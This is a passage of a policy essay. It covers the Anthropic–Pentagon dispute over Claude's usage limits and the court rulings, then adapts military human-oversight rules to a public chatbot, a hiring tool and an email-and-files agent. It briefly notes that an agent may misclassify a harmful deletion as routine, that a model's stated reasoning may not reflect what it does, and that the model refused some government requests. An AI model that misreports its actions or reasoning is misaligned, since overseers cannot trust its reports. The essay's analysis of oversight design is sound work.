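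Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued mainly that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, citing its training and testing. He also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address and, as a matter of principle, that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

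The Pentagon's case was about authority over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote in a memo that the company could disable or alter the model during a war and had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

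That call is the strongest point in the Pentagon's case. The account comes from one side, and the California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is right, an offer meant to make the limit more flexible would have replaced a rule fixed in advance with an approval under time pressure. A supplier's executive would have been the last person to approve an action, without having the intelligence behind it or any duty to answer for the result.

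Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. That afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered his department to label the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The strikes on Iran began the next day. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Anthropic's models to support them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

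### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She struck down the designation under the first law and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

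On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report published by myMotherLode, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

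The courts drew different conclusions from overlapping facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change a model or shut it down once the department has installed it. The government had dropped its claim to the contrary. But the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court also cited cases in which the model had refused government requests. Lin's order describes one refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff were using the ordinary commercial version.

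At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies equally to any replacement. The government conceded this in the California case, where its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not yet decided, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought it would probably grant the request. The Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI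 work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, though earlier versions of the terms did contain more restrictions.

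### A supplier's rule inside a chain of command

Lin ruled on the punishment, and the appeals court ruled on whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Neither decided whether a company should be able to limit how an army uses its product. Anthropic's terms resembled rules of engagement, but lacked the reports and punishments that make soldiers follow them. Anthropic had agreed the terms with the companies that supplied Claude to the department, in a chain of contracts much like the one behind a school's tutoring app. It could not directly see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms, so they worked only as long as the military chose to follow them.

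The Pentagon considers the law and its own chain of command sufficient safeguards. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but they have little control over a company's executives. A supplier with different politics could use the same leverage as Anthropic to obstruct a war its owner opposed. This is a serious objection to suppliers setting limits, even for people who agree with Anthropic's two.

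The argument against contracts for "all lawful uses" is that they offer less protection than they seem to. The law of war requires attackers to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons, but the detailed American rules on realistic testing and senior review are department policy, which the department can revise. In June, Trump ordered it to update the directive. A supplier that relies on the lawful-use term therefore has no assurance that anyone will test its model before building it into a weapon. The law of war also sets no standard for the surveillance of Americans at home.

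The Senate bill would write into law some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons, such as requiring the department to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. That would address part of Anthropic's concern and the Pentagon's complaint, since Congress, unlike a software company, has the authority to limit how the armed forces fight.

### Where the AI Act stops applying

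Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The lawyer Emanuele Gambula told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that the Act applies once someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, "even briefly". Conversely, if an army buys an ordinary office chatbot and uses it to rank targets, the Act does not cover that use.

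| Use of the same model | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army ranks targets | No |
| An intelligence agency looks for foreign spies | No, if the purpose is only national security |
| Border guards pick out people in drone video | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A bank scores loan applicants | Yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The developer offers the model to the European public | Yes, under the chapter on general-purpose models |

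A developer that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore keeps its duties under that chapter, such as providing technical documentation, but the army does not become a deployer with duties of its own.

### From the battlefield to the police

Military technology has a long history of civilian use. The US border agency has flown unarmed versions of the Predator drone since 2005. Besliu's AI examples involve face recognition. Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 used software from Corsight, along with the consumer product Google Photos, to help identify potential targets. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs collected from the internet, reportedly works closely with the US immigration agency ICE.

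These examples show that the same companies serve both militaries and police, so a tool can move from one to the other with little change except the customer. None of them follows a single product from war into policing, and Clearview moved the other way, selling to American police before Ukraine's defence ministry began using it in 2022.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the model. Gambula replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Armies probably do test what they buy, but for different failures. Suppose software at a military checkpoint wrongly flags 5% of harmless people. If 200 people pass a day, soldiers stop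 ten of them without cause, which a commander might accept to keep out a bomber. At a border with 100,000 crossings a day, the same setting would flag 5,000 innocent travellers.

The software may be equally accurate for the army and the border force, but the border force would need a different setting and new tests. The AI Act's two-person check on face matches may not catch the errors, because the Act allows exceptions for border work. A regulator could require the police or border force to obtain the training and test records before the first civilian use, and to reject the product if the army or the manufacturer keeps them secret.

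### Whether the rule should follow the use

The differences between targeting and civilian AI mostly come from how a model is used, so they remain even when the same model is used for both. An intelligence analyst who asks Claude about a suspected rocket store is working on a named target, under humanitarian law, for a commander who is accountable for the strike. None of these conditions applies if the analyst asks Claude about a rash that evening.

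The Pentagon's first response to Anthropic applied to the company as a whole. Hegseth's order barred contractors from all business with it, including work unrelated to the military. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers soon retreated from this and told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department.

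Some problems, however, come from the model rather than its use. The same training shapes its answers about the rocket store and the rash, and either answer can be wrong yet sound certain. Nobody can test the model for every use, and its developer usually knows the most about how it fails. A regulator could therefore set human oversight rules according to how a model is used, and also require developers to tell every customer what they have tested, which faults they know of and what each new version changes. Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons is an example of such information. A commander would need to know this even if Anthropic had no right to forbid the use.

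## Three worked cases: a chatbot, a hiring tool and a software agent

A regulator who wants to borrow a military rule has to ask what the rule achieves, which conditions it relies on, whether civilian use meets them and what could replace any that are missing. The answers differ for a public chatbot, a hiring tool and an agent that handles email and files. For each, the regulator can start with a rule copied from targeting, see where it fails and rewrite it. The user numbers, harm rates, review times, catch rates and other inputs for these systems are invented for illustration unless the text names a source.

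### A public chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users who each have one conversation a week, and one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm. That comes to 500 people a week. The copied rule might read:

> A trained person shall approve every reply about health, self-harm or money before the user sees it.

The rule, like approval of a strike, is meant to make someone weigh the effects beforehand. Limiting it to three topics makes it less impractical than checking every reply. If one conversation in ten contains five replies on these topics, about 3,500 full-time reviewers could read them all at 20 seconds each, and a large company could hire that many. But the reviewers would know nothing about the user beyond the text, and for many replies they would have no standard to apply. The wait could also do harm, for example to a user who writes that she has taken too many tablets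 and needs emergency advice at once.

So the regulator has to drop approval of replies and look for a decision that a person can weigh. The provider makes such a decision each time it releases a new version. It can give the new version to a random group of users, keep a similar group on the old one, and compare how often each version produces harmful conversations.

The groups must be large because the harm is rare. Suppose the provider wants to notice if an update doubles the rate from 1 to 2 per 100,000. By convention, researchers often accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, each group needs about

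*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for that significance and power. With these rates, *n* is about 2.4 million. The provider would expect about 24 harmful conversations in the old group and 47 in the new one.

The trial therefore exposes about 24 more people to harm, whereas releasing the update to everyone would harm 500 more every week. The trial needs less than 10% of the chatbot's users for one week. Software could flag suspicious conversations for people to read, without showing them which version produced each one. If it caught every harmful conversation and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless ones, ten people could spend five minutes on each flagged conversation and finish in a week. If it missed half the harmful conversations, both trial groups would have to be twice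 as large.

A regulator should not simply adopt the researchers' conventions, since at 80% power the provider would miss one in five doublings. Holding back a harmless update for a few weeks is much less serious than releasing a harmful one, so the provider could accept more false alarms. The table shows what this and other choices would require.

| What the provider wants to notice | Size of each group |
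|---|---|
| Harm doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000, with 80% power | 2.4 million conversations |
| The same doubling with 95% power, holding back one harmless update in ten | 2.6 million conversations |
| Harm rising by a fifth, from 1 to 1.2 per 100,000, with 80% power | 43 million conversations |
| Users showing signs of attachment rising by a fifth, from 0.15% to 0.18%, with 80% power | 290,000 users |

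With about 9% more conversations, the provider can cut its chance of missing a doubling from 20% to 5%. But if it makes 50 harmless updates a year, it would hold back about five of them instead of one.

The rise of a fifth is harder to detect, because the trial would need two groups of 43 million, more than the chatbot's whole user base. Four updates in a row that each raise the harm by a fifth would roughly double it, and trials that compare each version only with the one before would probably miss every step. The provider therefore also needs to compare new versions with a fixed one, such as a version from a year earlier that it keeps running for a small group.

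Detecting slow harm means following users over time instead of reviewing single conversations. The 0.15% in the table is OpenAI's 2025 estimate for ChatGPT. Signs of attachment are much more common than serious injuries, so a provider that kept users on the same version for several months could detect a modest rise in those signs with far fewer users. Attachment is only a warning sign, and someone would still have to find out whether those users were worse off.

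The corrected rule moves the approval to the release:

> Before a change reaches more than a tenth of users, the provider shall compare it with the current version and one from a year earlier, using randomly assigned users and a published list of harms. The comparison shall have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of each harm. A named executive shall decide on the release and record the evidence, including staff objections. The provider shall keep the previous version ready and restore it within a day if harm has doubled.

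This rule suits only large providers. A homework app with 100,000 weekly users would need almost a year to collect 4.7 million conversations, so its maker would have to rely on the model developer's comparison and on tests that include many dangerous situations. The rule also makes users part of an experiment. Companies already do this when they release updates gradually and compare versions for commercial reasons, but a regulator could require them to tell users and to stop a trial early if the new version does badly.

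In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires safeguards on companion chatbots, partly to stop children forming unhealthy bonds with them (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law sensibly does not require anyone to approve replies. But the number of referrals can rise because more users are in danger, because detection has improved or because the product has grown. The report would be more useful if it gave the referral rate for each version of the chatbot.

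Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cannot yet fill the gap even for advice about money. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than individual recommendations fall outside regulation altogether, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He thought the boundary might eventually have to move but left that decision to Parliament.

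### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

An employer builds a tool on a general-purpose model to score job applications. It receives 8,200, and the tool recommends rejecting 8,000 of them. Here the regulator could copy the military model almost directly:

> A named recruiter shall approve every rejection before it takes effect and shall answer for it.

This case is the closest to targeting. The decision has one identifiable person on each side, there is time before it takes effect, and the job's requirements and equality laws provide a legal test. The employer can give the recruiter orders, much as a commander can give orders to subordinates. But the rule mentions none of the things that make a commander's approval worth having.

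Reading 8,000 rejected applications at two minutes each takes about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At 20 seconds each, it takes 44 hours. If the employer allows the recruiter one 40-hour week, each applicant gets 18 seconds, enough to glance at the score and click. The recruiter would have approved every rejection and could be blamed for all of them, even though the tool would have made the decisions.

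British evidence suggests that this is common. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, studied employers that automate parts of recruitment. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many of them were probably relying on decisions made solely by software. Most had believed that their tools only supported decisions, according to *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The ICO tests whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. If not, the law treats the decision as fully automated, even if a recruiter formally signs it off.

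California's privacy rules contain a similar test. They cover job applicants, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027, as Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* explains. Under the definition of human involvement quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

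However, the Californian test determines whether the rules apply at all. An employer whose recruiters pass it is not using "automated decisionmaking technology" in the legal sense and avoids the related duties. Employers therefore have a reason to describe their reviewers generously, and a regulator needs evidence of what they actually do. Neither test mentions time, although the NATO team's list of conditions for control does. A recruiter with 18 seconds may know how to read a score and have the authority to disagree with it, but not have enough time to do either.

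The strongest recent rule on human review covers dismissal rather than hiring. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text, under which an employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee receives written notice and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

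The ban on using uncorroborated output works like the military rule that a doubtful target counts as a civilian. The output cannot be used unless something else supports it, so the reviewer does not have to prove the software wrong. The law also puts the burden of proof on the employer once someone has shown that it used such a system for the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the procedure, and it will need records to do so.

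SB 947 also has weaknesses that a hiring rule should not copy. The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse system has logged a worker's sick leave as absence without permission, the reviewer can find the absence in the log and confirm the dismissal. Outdated records about a building can pass a targeting review in the same way. The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out, so an employer could argue that the score was only one factor. The civil penalty is $500 for each violation, which is modest for a single dismissal. The law names only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers, though they can also ask a court for damages.

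Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling its restrictions too broad and its notification requirements unfocused. It would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The narrower law leaves out job applicants, who are the least able to protect themselves because they usually know only that they were not chosen, whereas dismissed employees know their work records and their colleagues.

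British law used to ban fully automated decisions, with exceptions. Since 5 February 2026 it has generally permitted them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox (2026) explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, though stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. The ICO must write a statutory code on automated decisions, which is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty* (2026). The EU has kept the general restriction in Article 22 of its data protection regulation. EU penalties can be much larger than California's, and Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

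An employer can save review time without cutting every review to 20 seconds. Suppose 5,000 of the 8,000 applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires. A recruiter can confirm each of these from the file in ten seconds. The other 3,000 fell short on judgements such as "relevant experience" and need two minutes each. The total is about 114 hours, less than half the 267 hours needed to give every applicant two minutes. The military procedure makes a similar distinction between verifying what an object is and judging whether an attack on it would be proportionate.

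Sampling cannot replace individual review here. With 44 hours, the recruiter could read one rejection in six for two minutes each and estimate the tool's error rate quite well. But no human would have reviewed the other five in every six, and an accurate error rate does not help an applicant the tool wrongly rejected. For the chatbot, sampling was acceptable because nobody was making a decision about a particular user.

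The recruiter also has to be free to disagree in practice. If the manager asks why she advanced 60 applicants whom the tool had rejected, but never asks why she confirmed the other 7,940, she will soon confirm more. A better rule would therefore read:

> An employer may reject an applicant on a software score only after a recruiter has read the application and recorded a job-related reason that does not rest on the score. If the recruiter finds no such reason, the application stays in consideration. The employer must show the recruiter the whole application, the job's criteria and the tool's known weaknesses, and must allow at least two minutes for any rejection that rests on judgement. The recruiter may advance an applicant without permission, and the employer must not penalise the recruiter for disagreeing with the tool. In a random tenth of cases, the recruiter must decide before seeing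 the score.

The random tenth lets the employer measure the tool's influence. If recruiters would advance 15% of applicants without seeing the score but only 2% after seeing it, the score determines most of the decisions. The employer would then find it hard to keep claiming that the tool only gives advice, although the finding would not prove the recruiters right, since they have biases of their own. Recruiters can get round the two-minute minimum more easily, by leaving a file open while they read email, so the employer still needs to plant known errors and count how many the recruiters catch.

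The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), non-binding guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests monitoring two simpler indicators, how often people override the system and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or a short response time may mean that people are approving everything. Both figures are easy to collect, and a median review time of four seconds would be strong evidence of this. The override rate is harder to interpret, because a recruiter using an excellent tool should rarely disagree with it. If the employer set a target for the override rate, recruiters could meet it by advancing a few applicants at random.

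The framework includes an account by X0PA, a company that sells AI agents for recruitment. Its customers keep people in charge of shortlisting and final selection, see the reasons for each ranking, and are told that the agents can misread unusual careers. This information is useful to a reviewer, but X0PA gives no figures on how long recruiters spend reviewing the rankings or how often they disagree with them. A fluent explanation may also make a wrong ranking more persuasive.

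A recruiter cannot detect a small bias by looking at a single file. If the tool rejects women slightly more often than men with similar records, each rejection can look reasonable, so the employer has to compare rejection rates between groups even if each review is careful. Rejected applicants can also help, and they are better placed to point out a mistake than the targets of a strike. As Kowalczewska notes, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to an explanation of the system's role.

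### An agent with access to email and files

An office worker uses an agent that reads her email, edits files on the company's shared drive and sends messages in her name. In a typical day it takes 200 actions. The copied rule is short:

> An agent shall take no action until its user has approved it.

At ten seconds each, 200 approvals take about 33 minutes a day. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, such as opening a document or saving a draft. By the third day, the person approving them would probably let dangerous ones through too, as the software testers in Anthropic's study did with most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

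Suppose only ten of the 200 actions are both impossible to reverse and capable of serious harm. Reviewing them for three minutes each takes 30 minutes. The worker spends about the same attention as before but can now open the attachment, check the address and ask a colleague.

How much more protection this gives depends on how many harmful actions fall among those ten and how well the worker checks them. If a ten-second glance catches 10% of harmful actions, requiring approval for every action stops 10% of them. If 80% of the serious harm lies in the ten important actions and a three-minute check catches 60% of it, the narrower rule stops 48%. If only half of the harm lies in those ten and the check catches a third of it, the narrower rule still stops about 17%.

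Neither rule stops most of the harm in the less favourable case, so the agent also needs limits that don't depend on the worker. The narrower rule also relies on the actions being sorted correctly. If the agent sorts them, it can misunderstand its task and classify deleting a customer list as routine tidying. The mail server and the shared drive should apply the rule instead, because they carry out the actions.

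Under IMDA's framework, organisations should require approval at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and irreversible actions. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Requiring approval for every communication would bring back the original problem. If the agent sends 60 emails a day, reviewing each for three minutes would take three hours. The company can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. It can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that the worker can recall them, and keep deleted files for 30 days. The worker would then approve only messages that go to a new outside address or carry a confidential file.

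The approval request has to describe the action accurately. The framework recommends short requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs, and gives CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, as an example. When the agent proposes a complicated command, the user sees a plain-language explanation, for instance that the command will back up a database without changing it. This helps people who cannot read the command. But if the agent writes the explanation, it can repeat its own mistake about the command. The framework also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. A request to approve an email should therefore show the recipient, subject and attachments as the mail server records them.

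CodeBuddy's permissions also last for different periods. Reading a file needs no approval, permission to edit lasts for one session, and permission to run a given command can be permanent within a project. If a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software requests approval again. A standing permission can outlast the circumstances in which someone gave it, a problem armed forces would recognise. For example, permission to email a supplier may be harmless until the company sues that supplier, so permissions should expire.

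Terminal 3, a data security company in Hong Kong, relies more on limits set in advance. According to IMDA, its payroll agent can act each month only after the human resources director has issued a digital authorisation that lists the records it may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything else, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The director makes one considered decision a month, much as a commander limits a weapon's area and duration before launch. That maximum would not stop the correct total from being paid into the wrong account, so the company also needs to check account details independently.

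A corrected rule would combine these measures:

> An agent may act only in the accounts and folders that its owner has listed, and the systems holding them shall refuse everything else. Those systems shall keep actions reversible where they reasonably can. An action that cannot be reversed and could cause serious harm shall wait for a person's approval. The system that will carry out the action shall show that person its record of what will happen. If nobody answers, the action shall not go ahead. If the agent requests more than 20 such approvals in a day, it shall stop until its owner has found out why.

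The rule that an action is refused when nobody answers comes from IMDA's framework, which recommends denying actions by default if human supervisors are unreachable. The American rule on breaking off an engagement is similar. The cap on approvals protects the worker's attention, since 60 requests would take her three hours and she would start skimming. Reaching the cap would also reveal a change in the agent's task or behaviour that nobody had noticed.

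Financial regulators have moved in a similar direction. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them internationally, told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board also dropped advice from its June draft to treat AI as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping the advice was wise, because comparing an agent to an employee suggests a chain of command. A manager can expect an employee to ask about a strange instruction and to worry about being dismissed. An agent may do neither, so the firm has to restrict the agent's access to accounts and files.

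The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that Britain's FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible for an AI system whether the firm built it or bought it. Firms must be able to show how much autonomy their systems have and which controls apply in real time. The FCA also plans to extend incident reporting to significant AI failures and near misses. Most agents in finance may still be closer to the hiring tool than to the office agent. Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

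A consumer who uses an agent at home has no company behind her to list folders or examine records. Consumers do seem to distinguish advice from action. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a survey, cited by UK regulators, in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. But people who distrust an agent in a survey may still click "allow" when they want a restaurant table. The provider must therefore set limits for consumers by default, and others can enforce them. The FCA has asked financial firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and a bank could refuse large ones until the customer confirms them separately.

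The user's approval is also not enough, because an agent's actions affect other people. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026), an article by an executive director of the ICO, gives the example of an agent that asks for the user's contacts to send invitations. The user can agree, but the agent also collects the addresses of friends who have not. The ICO expects developers to build in privacy from the outset and plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. A rule for consumer agents should limit what they may do with other people's data, even if the user has approved every step.

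### Verdicts on the military rules

The table shows how the main military rules apply to the three cases. "Adapt" means that the rule's purpose still holds but has to be met by a different person, at a different time or by a different method.

| Military rule | Public chatbot | Hiring tool | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action beforehand | Drop: most replies involve no decision, and waiting can do harm | Keep: each rejection affects one person, but the rule must guarantee time | Adapt: approve only irreversible actions with serious consequences |
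| A known legal test applies to each decision | Adapt: set standards for listed harms and measure how often each version breaches them | Keep: job criteria and equality law supply a test | Adapt: check the action against what the owner has authorised |
| In case of doubt, hold back | Adapt: delay the update, because refusing to answer can leave users worse off | Keep: the application stays in consideration | Keep: the action does not go ahead without an answer |
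| Superiors give orders and answer for subordinates | Drop for users, who are under nobody's command; make an executive answer for releases | Adapt: the employer can instruct recruiters but must not punish disagreement | Drop for the agent, which cannot answer for anything; its owner and provider remain responsible |
| Trained and certified operators | Drop: the public will not take a course | Adapt: test recruiters with planted errors | Adapt: train employees, and protect consumers through default limits |
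| Limits on area, duration and number | Adapt: limit how many users receive an untested version | Adapt: restrict the tool to stated criteria for one job | Keep: the systems it uses can enforce lists, expiry dates and caps |
| People can deactivate the system | Adapt: restore the previous version, because many people rely on the service | Adapt: suspend the tool and review its earlier rejections again | Keep: cancel its access, with safe stopping points planned in advance |
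| A new review follows a material change | Keep: every update can change millions of conversations | Keep: a new model or a new type of job can change who is rejected | Keep: access to another account creates new risks even if the model is the same |
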